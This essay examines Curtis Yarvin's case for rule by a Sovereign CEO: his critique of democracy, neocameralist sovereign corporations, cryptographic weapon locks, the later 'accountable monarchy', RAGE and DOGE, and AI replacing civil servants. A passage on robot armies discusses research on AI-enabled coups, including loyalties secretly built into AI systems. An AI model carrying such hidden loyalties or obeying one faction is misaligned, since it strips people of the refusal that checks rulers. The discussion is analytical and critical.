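# Curtis Yarvin's case for CEO-style monarchy and the place of AI in it

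## Who Yarvin is and why he rejects democracy

Curtis Yarvin (born 1973) is an American programmer and political writer who wants to replace democratic government with a Sovereign CEO, one person who commands the whole state as a chief executive commands a company. In 2002 he began Urbit, a project to build a network of personal servers, and from 2007 to 2014 he wrote the blog Unqualified Reservations under the pen name Mencius Moldbug. Since 2020 he has written the newsletter Gray Mirror. According to emptywheel's *The Beginnings of Curtis Yarvin* (2025), the newsletter began as drafts for a book, a policy manual for the leader of a regime that would replace the present American one. A New Yorker profile carried by Magzter names among his fans the technology investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, and J. D. Vance, now the US vice president.

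Yarvin's case dates from 2007 and at first had nothing to do with AI. It explains why, in his view, elections do not determine who governs, and argues that one person should govern.

### Why he thinks elections do not govern

Yarvin's first claim is that voters have almost no control over the state. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 160*, he said the president does not really run the executive branch, because Congress dictates the agencies' policies and budgets in fine detail, and agency staff testify before Congress and never before the White House. He said members of Congress do not run it either. Newcomers have no seniority and spend their time raising money, while lobbyists and activists draft the bills. Incumbents keep their seats about 98 percent of the time in the House and a little over 90 percent in the Senate. He thinks voting does give people a feeling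 that they matter, much as a football fan feels when cheering at the television. In his view, reformers of the early twentieth century deliberately cut voters off from power because the politicians of the day were corrupt.

Some of this is easy to dispute. The political scientist Daniel Drezner replies in *Am I Supposed To Take Curtis Yarvin Seriously?* that the other branches have been handing power to the president for half a century, and that presidents have also tightened their control over the agencies. The incumbency figure is better founded, but the majority can still change often, because a few seats can decide a closely divided House. Yarvin used the figure again in a 2025 debate with the political theorist Danielle Allen and called the House "a buffer against democracy". Harvard Magazine's *Danielle Allen Debates Far-Right Blogger Curtis Yarvin* (2025) reports that Allen agreed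 incumbency was a serious problem but concluded that Americans should renovate their democracy. If the problem is that votes have too little effect, giving them more is at least as natural a remedy as abolishing them.

Yarvin rejects that remedy because of his second claim, which is about where opinions come from. He calls universities and the press "the Cathedral" and says they hold the real power in a democracy. emptywheel's *Yarvin Explains Why He's Writing* (2025) quotes a 2007 passage in which he describes them as "essentially one large institution" with few ideological quarrels inside it. In Unqualified Reservations' *OL8* (2008), a chapter of his open letter to progressives, he writes that universities formulate policy and the press persuades the public to support it. He places the permanent civil service below them and groups it with the advocacy organizations that try to influence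 it.

Yarvin describes the Cathedral as a peer-to-peer network with no leader or central committee, and concedes that it takes quite a bit of thought to see why Harvard, Yale and the New York Times agree so reliably. He calls the result guided popular sovereignty, in which the people are always right unless they stray, and educators then correct them. His main evidence is the student movement of the 1960s. He writes that most American voters opposed it, yet the children of this "silent majority" are far less likely than their parents to express the views of George Wallace, the segregationist who ran for president in 1968.

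That shows opinion moving toward the universities' views, which ordinary persuasion could explain as well as guidance could. Yarvin offers no way to tell the two apart. He also wrote in 2008 that active resistance to the Cathedral was negligible, which is hard to maintain now that the US vice president cites him.

The third claim is that when many offices share power, nobody answers for the result. Yarvin thinks a government should be "secure, responsible, and effective", and that divided power makes it none of these. Commonweal summarizes his argument as saying that the more widely a society distributes power, the harder it becomes to use efficiently, and the state grows as it tries to placate competing interests. When Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, suggested giving each of twenty policy areas its own executive, Yarvin asked whether he could imagine running a company that way. Rutt replied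 that his twenty executives would be more like the heads of Tesla, Ford and Boeing, whose businesses have little to do with one another. Yarvin allowed that it depended on what one was doing, and moved on. He should probably have discussed the objection further, because the market economy, whose output he admires, consists of many separately run firms with nobody in command of the whole.

The worst governments of the twentieth century were dictatorships, which is a problem for any case against democracy. Yarvin responded in August 2007 in *Against political freedom*, on Unqualified Reservations. He argues that fascism, communism and liberal democracy all descend from the democratic movement of the nineteenth century. All three claim to embody the People and work hard to manage public opinion, so he blames democracy for Hitler and Stalin. He finds it hard to imagine the First World War in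 a world where the Hohenzollerns, Habsburgs and Romanovs "still reigned and ruled". But all three families were on their thrones in the summer of 1914, and their emperors ordered the mobilizations. Yarvin could answer that they no longer truly ruled, but if he can decide so freely who counts as a real monarch, it is hard to name any disaster that would count against monarchy.

### The argument from effective organizations

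Even a sound diagnosis would not show that one person should rule. Yarvin makes his most compact case for this in *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, a Gray Mirror essay from about 2022 that mostly dismisses the danger from AI. Near the end, he tells effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have, that "the only effective altruism is monarchism". He presents this as a theorem that needs two lemmas, each of which he feels is "true by inspection".

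Lemma A is that the government has the greatest potential to be effective of any organization in any civilization, because it has the most resources and a monopoly on force.

Yarvin's Lemma B is that all effective large organizations are monarchies, meaning they are "commanded by one person from the top down". His examples are armies, movies, restaurants, corporations, the Ford Foundation and the Center for Effective Altruism.

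Yarvin argues that effective altruists should want a government that is both altruistic and effective. Because he thinks an effective government must have a single commander, he concludes that they should work to establish an altruistic monarchy.

Lemma A is the less controversial of the two. A commenter under the essay correctly objected that the same facts make government the most potentially *destructive* organization. Yarvin can accept this, since he claims only potential, but it means that a mistake in the rest of the argument would have serious consequences.

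The argument depends on Lemma B, the claim that effective organizations have one commander. Even if the lemma is true, it does not follow that organizations with one commander are effective. At best it gives a necessary condition for good government, and many terrible governments, including North Korea's, meet it.

The lemma is also doubtful. Yarvin remarks that, "weirdly", most governments today are not run this way, and some of those governments work rather well. Switzerland has a seven-person executive whose presidency rotates among its members every year, and few would call it badly run. Either such countries are counterexamples, or Yarvin has decided in advance that no government without a monarch counts as effective, in which case the proof assumes its conclusion.

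Nothing in either lemma makes the monarch altruistic; Yarvin simply specifies one who is. In the last line of the proof, he replaces the phrase with "an accountable monarchy", his later name for one-person rule in which some institution can remove the ruler. Meaning well does not make a ruler removable, and the proof does not mention the mechanism that removal would require.

### Whether a state is like a firm

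Most of Yarvin's evidence for Lemma B comes from business. In a story he published in early 2021, which The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* retells, a revolution finds its new leader in the private sector, where "the art of monarchy had been perfected". He was already comparing government to business in 2007, when *Against political freedom* described the state as a business that owns a country, with the residents as its customers, and equated misgovernment with mismanagement. He refused the label "monarchist" at the time, writing that a family business was fine for a corner store but that anyone running a continent would want professionals.

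Yarvin put the point most simply in a January 2025 interview with the New York Times, where he suggested looking around the room and picking out everything made by a monarchy. He counted an Apple laptop because companies are "little monarchies". Drezner replies that this counts only the successes, because most start-ups are gone within ten years and chief executives were also responsible for DDT and the Bhopal gas disaster. He adds that the public goods governments must supply are harder to provide than private ones.

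The failures also matter because they weed out badly run firms. A bad chief executive faces creditors, courts and competitors. Customers buy elsewhere, staff resign, and the firm shrinks or dies while somebody better takes over its business. The products Yarvin sees around the room come from firms that survived this severe selection, but he credits them entirely to one-person command. A Sovereign CEO would keep the command and escape most of the selection, because the ruler would control the courts and dissatisfied residents would have to leave the country to change supplier. Yarvin saw at least part of this problem and tried to address it with his early schemes for shareholders and weapon locks.

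Yarvin himself once rejected this kind of evidence. In Unqualified Reservations he dismissed modern public policy as pseudoscience, because nobody can run controlled experiments on governments and uncontrolled ones "are not science". Yet he has since compared Apple with the government of California on stage, a comparison that has no controls.

In the Times interview, Yarvin also gave American precedents. He said that George Washington's administration looked a lot like a start-up, with Alexander Hamilton running the government as "the Larry Page of this republic" (Page co-founded Google). He said that Franklin Roosevelt "ran the New Deal like a start-up", citing a 1933 cabinet meeting described in the diary of Harold Ickes, the interior secretary. In that account, the labor secretary, Frances Perkins, brings a list of proposed projects. Roosevelt goes through the New York ones himself and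 declares them worthless, and everyone agrees to fix the bill and pass it through Congress.

In *The Anti-Democratic Impulse*, published in Outside the Beltway, the political scientist Steven Taylor did not see how a president who works with a cabinet and then takes a bill to Congress could be an argument for scrapping democracy. His better objection is that a prime minister with a legislative majority is already a chief executive who can carry out a coherent program, and still has to face the voters. If that is right, somebody could accept all of Lemma B and still support democracy, because the lemma is about how many people give the orders, not who chooses or dismisses them.

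Based on his diagnosis, Yarvin could reply that a prime minister also inherits a permanent civil service and a press that shapes what voters want. But this complaint about officials and journalists would only justify giving elected leaders more control over the bureaucracy. To justify abolishing elections, he would also need the Cathedral argument, with all its difficulties.

### The debate with Glen Weyl

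On September 4, 2025, Yarvin defended his position in New York against E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research who works on digital tools for democracy. Open to Debate's *Curtis Yarvin and E. Glen Weyl Debate* gives the motion as "Should the U.S. Be Ruled by a CEO Dictator?"

Much of the evening was spent arguing over examples. Yarvin pointed to Singapore, Dubai, Hong Kong and China under Deng Xiaoping. The Elysian's *So, America wants a dictator*, written by an audience member, contrasts those four with a count of 91 autocracies worldwide. According to Scanalyst's *USA*, a forum summary that is the fullest record of the arguments, Weyl cited research showing that countries that become democracies see incomes rise by about 20 percent in the long run. This is better evidence than any list of hand-picked examples because it concerns what happens when a country changes its system. Yarvin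 said that most failed dictatorships had failed because the democratic powers treated them as enemies and destroyed them. That may be true of some, but it doesn't explain the rulers who wrecked their countries with no outside help.

Weyl's best argument against comparing governments to corporations drew on his own employer, Microsoft. He said the company had multiplied its value under its chief executive, Satya Nadella, by decentralizing, and that the larger an organization grows, the more its success depends on distributed power and feedback. Yarvin answered that great firms are built by powerful founders, and he derided today's Microsoft as a "big co", as bureaucratic and inefficient as a government.

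This reply is weak because Microsoft is one of the most valuable companies in the world, and if it does not count as an effective large organization, Lemma B risks becoming true by definition. But Weyl's example supports his point less clearly than he suggested, because Nadella is still one person at the top and chose to decentralize. The case does show that a single head can succeed by giving power away, and Nadella answers to a board that can fire him.

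The two also clashed over law. According to Scanalyst, Yarvin called the rule of law outdated. He argued that if judges can interpret the law over a ruler's head, the state contains two rival powers, and a true sovereign must stand above both. In 2007, he had used law to explain why his chief executive would not be a dictator. He wrote that a dictator sits on top of "a pyramid of criminals", whereas a CEO holds office under a law that everyone can obey, and those who obey it will naturally outnumber and defeat those who break it. That defence does not apply to a ruler above the law, who would need some other restraint.

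## The sovereign corporation and how its ruler is held to account

In 2007, Yarvin proposed restraining a ruler who is above the law by giving him an employer. He called the design neocameralism, after cameralism, the governing philosophy of Frederick the Great of Prussia. Its basic insight, he wrote on Unqualified Reservations, was that well-governed states tended to be prosperous. A neocameralist state is a company whose shareholders hire a Sovereign CEO to run the country for profit. In a passage the Seasteading Institute quotes, Yarvin adds that owners can trade their shares freely and that the state exists for the "exclusive benefit of its shareholders".

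A year later, in *Patchwork* (2008), Yarvin extended the design to the whole world. In the series, reprinted in Cave Complex's *Patchwork, A Reader*, he imagines tens or even hundreds of thousands of tiny independent countries. Each territory, or patch, belongs to a sovereign corporation, a company that answers to no higher court or state. Yarvin calls this corporation the realm, a word he often also uses for the country it governs. He was inspired by how civilization seemed to him to have flourished where it was most politically divided, as in ancient Greece, medieval Italy and Europe before 1914. He admits that fourteenth-century Italy was very unstable, so much of the design concerns security.

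### What shareholders control and what residents get

Anonymous shareholders choose the CEO, whose decisions are final, but never manage anything themselves. In his first instalment, Yarvin allows for a board of directors between the shareholders and the CEO. In the second, he drops the board as an anachronism and renames the CEO the "Delegate", whom a majority of the shareholders can replace at any time and for any reason. He would also consider barring residents from owning shares, and so from having a say in who governs them, because they might vote for policies that benefit themselves at the other owners' expense.

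Yarvin says it is not for him to decide who gets the first shares, but he expects them to go largely to whoever already receives public money. For example, the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, then had a budget of about $30 billion a year. It would receive securities that pay the same amount and would never have to lobby Congress again. This is a clever way to buy off people who might otherwise resist, but it also makes one year's spending priorities permanent.

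Residents sign a covenant in which they promise to behave, and the realm promises to protect their persons and property, compensate them for crime, and let them leave with their families and belongings. The realm appoints the arbitrator for any dispute, and the CEO hears the final appeal and can suspend the covenant. Yarvin admits that residents have no means of enforcing it. They also have no privacy from the government, which takes their DNA and iris scans and tracks them in every public place. In return, he promises almost no crime and complete freedom of opinion, because a ruler who does not need popularity has no reason to care what anyone thinks.

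Exit, a resident's ability to leave for another realm, replaces the vote. Yarvin expects it to work through property values. He suggests a tax under which owners set a price on their own real estate, offer to sell at that price, and pay a percentage of it each year. The realm's income then depends on how much people will pay to live there. He argues that a realm will lose residents if it mistreats them, and that locking them in will drive away tourists and immigrants and damage its reputation. He points out that North Korea was more industrialized than the South before the war and is now worth far less.

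The Korean example is less reassuring than Yarvin intends. It shows that a closed country becomes poor, but the family that closed North Korea is still in power. Yarvin could fairly reply that North Korea has no shareholders to dismiss its ruler, but that would mean the shareholders protect residents, rather than the freedom to leave.

Leaving is also hard for ordinary people. The blogger Scott Alexander, in an essay that Cave Complex also reprints, observes that property, friends, family and jobs keep most people where they are. Americans can already move between states with quite different taxes, schools and gun laws, but he sees little sign that many do so for political reasons. The right to leave is also of little use unless another realm will take the emigrant. Yarvin acknowledges this condition, which is hardest on residents whose work earns a realm nothing.

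### Why an owner would not plunder

Yarvin relies on the owners' greed to keep the government decent. Some invented numbers show how this is supposed to work. Suppose a realm earns a profit of 10 billion a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. A permanent stream of income is worth the annual sum divided by the interest rate, so the realm is worth 200 billion. Suppose also that the owners could collect 30 billion at once by seizing their residents' savings, but that this would frighten residents and investors and cut later profits to 8 billion a year. The realm would then be worth 160 billion, and the owners would have 190 billion in total. That is 10 billion less than they started with, so a permanent owner would not seize the savings.

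A ruler who expects only three years in office, and who can keep what the realm earns in that time, gains more by plundering. He collects 54 billion if he plunders (30 billion at once and 8 billion in each of three years) and 30 billion if he refrains. At 5 percent interest, restraint would pay better only if he expected to rule for more than 28 years.

| Invented example, in billions | Refrain | Plunder |
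|---|---|---|
| Permanent owner, 5% interest | 200 | 190 |
| Permanent owner, 8% interest | 125 | 130 |
| Ruler with three years left, no discounting | 30 | 54 |

At the 8 percent rate in the middle row, even a permanent owner does better by plundering, because distant profits count for less. Investors demand high returns where they fear coups and confiscation, and they would probably fear both in a new kind of state with no court above it. The profit motive therefore protects residents best in realms that investors already consider safe.

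The last row is a problem for Yarvin because his ruler is an employee. The neoreactionary essay *The Dark Enlightenment* includes the argument that a temporary caretaker will exploit a country more short-sightedly than a king who owns it, because the caretaker owns only its current use. The argument is aimed at elected politicians, but it also applies to a hired CEO.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on smart contracts, raised a related objection in the comments on Yarvin's blog in 2007. He argued that the ruler of a sovereign state has entirely different incentives from the manager of a private company, because the ruler commands the police who would arrest a manager for emptying the company's accounts. Yarvin defended himself at the time, but at least one longtime reader thought he never answered the objection satisfactorily. The blog's official archive omits the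 comments at Yarvin's request, so new readers there don't see the best early criticism of his theory.

### The cryptographic weapon lock

Yarvin's solution is to give the shareholders, who own the state, control of its weapons through cryptographic locks. Each weapon works only with digital authorization that traces back to the shareholders. They jointly hold a root key, which they must use regularly to renew the CEO's authority. The CEO in turn authorizes the officers, and so on down to the lock on each weapon.

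The owners hold the key jointly through secret sharing, a technique that dates from 1979. For example, a board might have nine directors, any five of whom can act. The numbers are invented, and in Yarvin's final version the shareholders would share the key themselves. In the standard method, each director receives one point on a polynomial curve of degree four, and the key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. Any five points determine the curve, but four are compatible with every possible key, so four directors who conspire learn nothing about it.

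Suppose the CEO begins confiscating property, and five directors sign an order that transfers his authority to a successor. He refuses to go and tells the army to arrest them. His guards' weapons work only until their current codes expire. Units that accept the successor receive new codes, so a small loyal force can defeat a much larger disloyal one. Yarvin allows a day to authorize the replacement, and another day or two before she can have her predecessor "captured and shot".

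A CEO who sees this coming can use the police to seize five directors before the vote and force them to renew his authority for as long as he holds them. Raising the threshold to eight signatures would make that harder, but then the whole army's weapons could stop working if any two directors died or were captured by an enemy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Alexander suggests that the directors could live abroad, or that cryptography could hide who they are and how they vote. They could then dismiss any ruler who started looking for them. This would help if they noticed the search in time.

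The locks also depend on the people who build and service them. Good cryptography makes a signature practically impossible to forge, but it cannot stop a technician from replacing the part that checks signatures. A CEO could order a routine software update that swaps the shareholders' root key for his own, months before anyone thinks of dismissing him. He could also buy rifles without locks. In either case, the directors could follow the procedure correctly and still have no control over those weapons.

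Yarvin also wants the locks because he thinks secure rulers are gentler. He argues that Stalin had to murder to stay in power because any of the old Bolsheviks could have taken his place. If no rival can seize the army, the ruler doesn't need purges or propaganda. The argument has some merit, but it explains only the violence that comes from fear. A secure ruler can still be greedy or cruel, and if the shareholders ever lost the key, the locks would protect him from everyone else as well as from his rivals.

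### Loyal soldiers and robot armies

Another critic, Devin Finbarr, warned in an Econlib comment thread (2009) that generals might fight one another for the state's revenues. He also argued that the present system, whatever its faults, is a successful military Schelling point, meaning an arrangement that people stick to because each expects the others to. Soldiers obey elected governments partly because they assume other soldiers will. Finbarr asked whether returning to privately owned government was worth breaking that arrangement.

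Yarvin agreed about the danger and said it was why the state needed a cryptographic chain of command. "In the 21st century, technology obviates loyalty," he wrote. He argued that if weapons ultimately respond only to the shareholders, everyone will expect the shareholders to win. This new Schelling point would be stronger than the existing one, which he said was decaying anyway. His answer works if soldiers trust the cryptographic locks. If they suspect tampering, they will again have to guess which side the other units will join.

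Yarvin first brings automation into the design when he tells the imagined CEO of San Francisco that an angry mob would be no threat, because "all will be massacred by your invincible robot armies". In the next instalment, the shareholders hold the master encryption keys to these armies. He is partly joking and never explains how the robots would work, but they would solve a problem that weapon locks cannot. A lock can stop a soldier from firing without permission but cannot make him fire when ordered. In Manila in 1986, troops declined to fire on the crowds blocking their way, and Ferdinand Marcos fled the country. A robot army would remove that risk for the shareholders, but residents would lose a protection that people in even very bad states have sometimes had.

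Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a general argument of this kind in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, especially soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems can do that work, a very small group, or even one person, could take over a state and hold it. They worry both about systems that leaders openly make loyal to themselves and about loyalties that someone secretly builds into a system. In a realm, hidden loyalties would make the technician problem much worse. Someone who tampered with a human army's rifles would still have to persuade thousands of people, but one altered update might be enough to take control of an army of robots.

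The shareholders' authority depends completely on the locks. The sympathetic blog Anomaly UK, which thinks neocameralism would be good if the locks worked, argued in 2016 that a sovereign company cannot enforce its owners' votes without them. Yarvin had made much the same point when he wrote that the neocameralist state could not have existed before the twenty-first century. But Anomaly UK doubts that the locks are practical, so it prefers a return to ordinary hereditary monarchy. This position is consistent, although it gives up the power of dismissal that was supposed to distinguish Yarvin's ruler from a traditional king.

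Even if the locks worked, the shareholders could still quarrel among themselves. Compact's *The fantasy of the CEO monarch* objects that shareholder meetings look a lot like the elections Yarvin despises, and that a country with tradable shares is always at risk of becoming an oligarchy. Yarvin anticipated part of this in his 2008 open letter, where he wrote that factions and parliamentary politics would return if the controllers disagreed about what good government meant. He therefore defined good government as profit, which every shareholder wants. Anomaly UK adds that the private interests of many different owners roughly cancel out.

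Shareholders' private interests stop cancelling out when somebody buys 51 percent of the shares. That owner could install a CEO who sells him the realm's best land cheaply, at the expense of the other shareholders and the residents. In an ordinary company, the minority could sue. Anomaly UK concedes that the cryptographic locks on the realm's weapons enforce shareholder votes but not these minority rights, and reports that Yarvin relies on competition between realms to supply whatever else is necessary. Investors would presumably avoid a realm that cheated its minority shareholders, but those shareholders would already have lost their money.

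### The later accountable monarchy

By the 2020s Yarvin had stopped saying much about government for profit. In December 2021 he gave a lecture in West Hollywood and published a version from memory on Gray Mirror as *Monarchism and fascism today*. In it he calls himself an absolute monarchist but says the monarch must be accountable. He proposes that the king carry a digital token that all the military's weapons need in order to work. Ideally, the military would be a drone force that only the king can command. A board of trustees could cancel the token by majority vote and issue a new one to somebody else. The trustees would have no other power over the king, and Yarvin hopes they would go decades without using this one.

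Yarvin's precedent is the permissive action link, the coded lock on American nuclear weapons. It protects a limited number of closely guarded warheads, whereas locks on every rifle and vehicle would be in the daily care of the people they are meant to restrain.

Yarvin keeps the trustees' identities secret from everyone, including one another, so that the king can't bribe or kidnap them. They confer anonymously and name their own successors. A trustee who fails to check in every two weeks automatically loses his powers to his successor, and one whose name leaks is expected to retire. This is a more serious attempt to solve the coercion problem than anything in Patchwork. But Yarvin also says the trustees should be distinguished figures who pick successors from their own social circle, so a suspicious king would have a fairly short list of candidates, and he could watch all of them if he had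 Patchwork's surveillance system.

Another weakness of the first board is that the first king appoints it from people he trusts. Yarvin suggests that these trustees start by retiring in favour of fully hidden successors, but the king's friends would still choose those successors. A king who appoints his own supervisors is already partway to capturing them, a problem Yarvin raises earlier in the same lecture. He says that fascist regimes brainwashed the party members they were supposed to answer to, and he calls capturing one's own accountability mechanism "a common failure mode".

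The trustees also lack the shareholders' clear test of success, which is profit. They are to judge the king by the welfare of the people, and reasonable trustees could disagree about that for years. Yarvin said in 2008 that this kind of disagreement would bring politics back, and he had introduced the profit test to avoid it.

Alexander made a broader charge in 2025. He wrote that the early Yarvin thought a modern populist dictatorship would end in disaster and insisted on three safeguards: a ruler who did not owe his position to voters, a board that could remove him, and a patchwork of competing city-states. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yarvin now encourages Donald Trump to act more like a dictator although none of these safeguards exists. Alexander lists sixteen conditions from the old posts and finds that the Trump administration meets none of them. He also thinks that without the safeguards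 a country can't be compared to a company, because no higher government makes a president obey the rules.

Alexander said he had not seen Yarvin explain where or why he changed his mind, and invited correction. Because Yarvin had once jokingly endorsed Joe Biden, Alexander allowed that he might simply feel bound to support whoever is in power, but thought it more likely that despair had led him to compromise. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten criticized the original scheme more harshly, writing that safeguards do not count as safeguards if they are nearly impossible to implement in full.

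The West Hollywood lecture gives Yarvin a partial defence, because it keeps both the locks and a board. But it drops the shareholders and the competing realms, and the king now comes to power as the charismatic leader of a mass movement who wins an election and then demands absolute authority. Yarvin once told his followers to avoid even leaflets and campaign contributions, arguing that right-wing populism was how one got Hitler. He now distinguishes his movement from fascism by saying that its supporters use their democratic power only once, to give it away. But nothing in the design would restrain the new king until he had appointed his trustees and fitted the locks, and he would have no obvious reason to do either quickly.

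## Replacing the civil service, from RAGE to AI

A new king would also inherit a civil service he had not chosen. Yarvin expects it to obstruct the king, so he wants all of it dismissed. His early blog posts called for mass firings, and in a 2012 talk to California technologists at the BIL conference, he named the idea RAGE, for "Retire All Government Employees".

### Retiring everyone at once

The journalist Corey Pein described the talk in a 2014 profile, which China Heritage's *Contra Trump* reprints. Yarvin ended by calling for a "national CEO", or "what's called a dictator", and said that Americans would have to "get over their dictator phobia". Although he thinks divided command ruins governments, he conceded that such a divided country might do better with two dictators, one for each party's states, as long as they worked together.

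Open Forum's *The rise of “techno-fascism”* (2025) summarizes the rest of the program. The state would pay its employees to leave and never return, but would keep the police and the military to prevent anarchy. The new rulers would seize government funds, ignore court orders declaring any of this unconstitutional, and stop funding universities, scientific institutions and NGOs. The payments to departing employees would serve the same purpose as the shares Yarvin offered to public agencies in 2008.

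In a February 2026 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Yarvin gave his fullest reasons for moving all at once, saying that "big things are actually easier than small things". He pointed to East Germany, where officers of the Stasi, the secret police, found their building locked one morning and went home. He argued that once an institution like that falls, morale collapses and the rest of the government doesn't resist, but that if a new ruler defeats only 40 percent of the old regime, the other 60 percent will regroup.

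Yarvin may be right about morale, but East Germany had a replacement government next door in West Germany, which sent officials east to help run the new administration. As Pein and Open Forum describe the 2012 talk, Yarvin's plan included a ruler, an army and a police force, but no staff to pay pensions immediately after the civil service was dismissed.

### The 2022 plan

Ten years later, Yarvin tried to fill that gap. In Gray Mirror's *The butterfly revolution* (2022), he imagined Donald Trump winning the 2024 election with a replacement government already assembled. Trump would be chairman of the board. He would choose an experienced executive as CEO in a televised process before the inauguration, and could fire him later. The CEO would run the executive branch "without any interference from the Congress or courts" and would probably also take over state and local governments. Yarvin added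 that the real Trump would never do anything like this, but that somebody should.

Yarvin called the plan completely legal. He argued that the Constitution makes the president the chief executive of his branch, that respecting Congress and the courts is only one of the president's duties, and that the president answers only to the voters. Voters would be a weaker check than this suggests, because state and local governments run American elections and the CEO would probably control those governments.

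The Nerd Reich's *'Reboot' Revealed*, an article in a newsletter hostile to Yarvin, quotes what he wrote about staff in the paywalled part of the essay. Trump would recruit a large, ideologically trained force and send it into the agencies on temporary appointments, without waiting for Senate confirmation. The recruits would first work out how the government functions, then run every institution they did not dismantle, ideally much better than before.

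Yarvin knew that a purge would fail without replacements. He needed many thousands of capable, loyal people ready to start on the same day, and that is probably the hardest part of the plan. He compared the CEO's powers to those of the Allied occupation authorities in Germany and Japan in 1945, but the comparison weakens his case, because in Japan the Americans governed through the existing ministries and left most civil servants in their jobs.

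### What happened under DOGE

Trump did win, and in January 2025 he created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the businessman Elon Musk led in practice. According to Reason (2025), Trump and Musk promised $2 trillion in cuts, but Congress formally cancelled only $9 billion, less than 0.5% of that amount. Total federal spending rose to about $7 trillion in 2025. Reason partly credits DOGE with the departure of an estimated 211,000 federal employees, roughly a tenth of the workforce, which Spoken Goods' *Scott Kupor's new plan to bring tech workers into the federal government* puts at 2.1 million.

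DOGE was due to run until July 2026. It disbanded eight months early, according to the Libertarian Institute's *DOGE’s Demise* (2025), although the administration disputed a Reuters report that it no longer existed. Federal employees told Rogelberg (2025), in *DOGE isn’t dead*, that the agencies had absorbed it, and many of its original members now hold permanent government jobs.

There is good evidence that people in DOGE knew Yarvin's work. In *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it* (Washington Post, May 2025), Jamison and Dwoskin quote an unnamed DOGE adviser who called it "an open secret that everyone in policymaking roles has read Yarvin". J. D. Vance and Blake Masters both cited RAGE in their 2022 Senate campaigns. In 2021 Vance advised Trump to fire every mid-level bureaucrat and defy the courts if they objected. But Yarvin was not advising DOGE, and he says he has never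 met Musk.

Critics who go further rely mostly on resemblance. The Nerd Reich writes "DOGE = RAGE" because Musk demanded mass resignations, locked staff out of their offices and acted as an unelected chief executive. The same article notes that the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's return, also called for a purge. Musk had already cut Twitter's staff in much the same way, so he hardly needed Yarvin to suggest it. The historian Joshua Tait seems about right in his comment to the Post that DOGE would probably have existed without Yarvin, but that Yarvin spent years "creating a justifying framework for it".

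Yarvin was displeased with the result. In March 2025 he gave the administration a C-minus and wrote that its power was "too high to sustain, but too low to succeed", as The Nerd Reich's *Curtis Yarvin Fears His Authoritarian Fantasy Is Flopping* (2025) reports. He told the Post that DOGE resembled an orchestra of chimpanzees trying to perform Wagner. In his view, the government had driven away scientists whose loyalty it could have won with more money and simpler grants. He also asked why anyone would close the Department of Education instead of using it to rebuild the schools. In a later essay, which Mediaite's *Philosopher Who Influenced JD Vance Calls the Trump Administration a ‘Tragedy’* covers, he concluded that the administration "has already lost".

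Danielle Allen, who debated Yarvin at Harvard, told the Post that the failures came from his theory, not from a distortion of it. But DOGE was a weak test of RAGE, because about nine in ten federal employees kept their jobs and no second team was waiting to take over. It was a better test of whether an executive can shrink the state without the legislature, and the executive mostly couldn't. Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure* reports that Congress later passed bipartisan spending laws that gave $653 million to the parent agency of Voice of America, which the administration had tried to shut down. Stanford Law School's *Why DOGE Failed* (2025) attributes the failure to an assumption within DOGE that all law is stupid and redundant. Yarvin now partly agrees, and said in the 2026 interview that Trump should have taken control of Congress first instead of relying on executive orders.

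### Rebuilding an agency from its files

Yarvin also drew a hopeful lesson from DOGE in the same interview, *Can Democracy Survive AI and Debt?* (2026), which The Peter McCormack Show presents as a discussion of AI as a "force multiplier". He said DOGE's young staff "were not operating in a highly AI-enabled way" but had found that they could take control of an agency through its IT systems. He thinks a government that used AI could go much further. His example was a hypothetical British government under Rupert Lowe, a right-wing member of Parliament from the Restore Britain party.

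The new government would first identify "all the real service points", meaning the places where people depend on the state, such as the office that issues import licenses. It would keep the staff who deliver those services, whom Yarvin puts at 5 to 10 percent of the total, and "instantly cut everything else". Technicians would copy the servers. A completely different and much smaller team would then take over the agency, with access to every file and every email the previous staff ever sent.

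Yarvin doesn't specify which of these jobs AI would do. Presumably models would read the files, work out how the agency operates and handle much of the routine work under the new team's supervision. If so, AI would replace the trained recruits that the 2022 plan needed. That would improve the plan, because its reliance on those recruits was its weakest part.

Essential services are harder to identify than Yarvin suggests, because the public wouldn't notice the absence of some essential workers until something went badly wrong. In February 2025, for example, the Energy Department dismissed several hundred people at the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, then reversed almost all of the dismissals within days.

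DOGE tried at least once to have AI judge what a department needed. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used a model to select Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. The software gave the model only the beginning of each contract, and the model valued some $35,000 contracts at $34 million. Today's models can read whole contracts and would make fewer mistakes of this kind. But somebody still has to decide what the department is for before a model can tell which contracts the department could do without.

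The figure of 5 to 10 percent is little more than a guess. It may be plausible for a foreign ministry, which Yarvin would abolish anyway. But it can't be right for Veterans Affairs, the largest civilian department in the American government, because most of its employees work in health care and many treat patients.

Yarvin defends cuts of this size by pointing to Twitter (now X), which he says Musk took "from like 3,000 engineers to like 30". CNBC reported a far higher number in January 2023, when it found that Twitter still had somewhat fewer than 550 full-time engineers. Musk told the BBC that April that he had cut the whole staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, or by roughly 80 percent. The site kept running, so the example shows that a large organization can survive losing most of its people. Yarvin concedes that some things broke and that the staff shrank through attrition, not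 all at once. Government failures such as missed pension payments are also harder to live with than broken features on X.

### What the files leave out

Much of the knowledge an agency depends on is in its employees' heads. In the 2019 thread *Killing People to Reboot Things*, Rao gives the example of air traffic control. Engineers have proposed systems in which planes coordinate directly with one another, but the existing system is decades old and depends on tacit knowledge that people have built up over the years. The switch is difficult because the old system has to keep planes apart until the new one can.

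AI makes this problem smaller because a model can read twenty years of emails, which no human team could do. Those emails contain plenty of informal knowledge, including complaints, workarounds and warnings about which form always causes trouble. But the model still can't learn what officials settled by telephone, or that everybody quietly ignored a rule because it was unworkable. The obvious remedy is to keep the old staff on full pay for a year or two to answer questions, and to compare their decisions with the new system's on the same cases. RAGE rules this out because employees would leave for good, and so does Yarvin's insistence on cutting everyone instantly.

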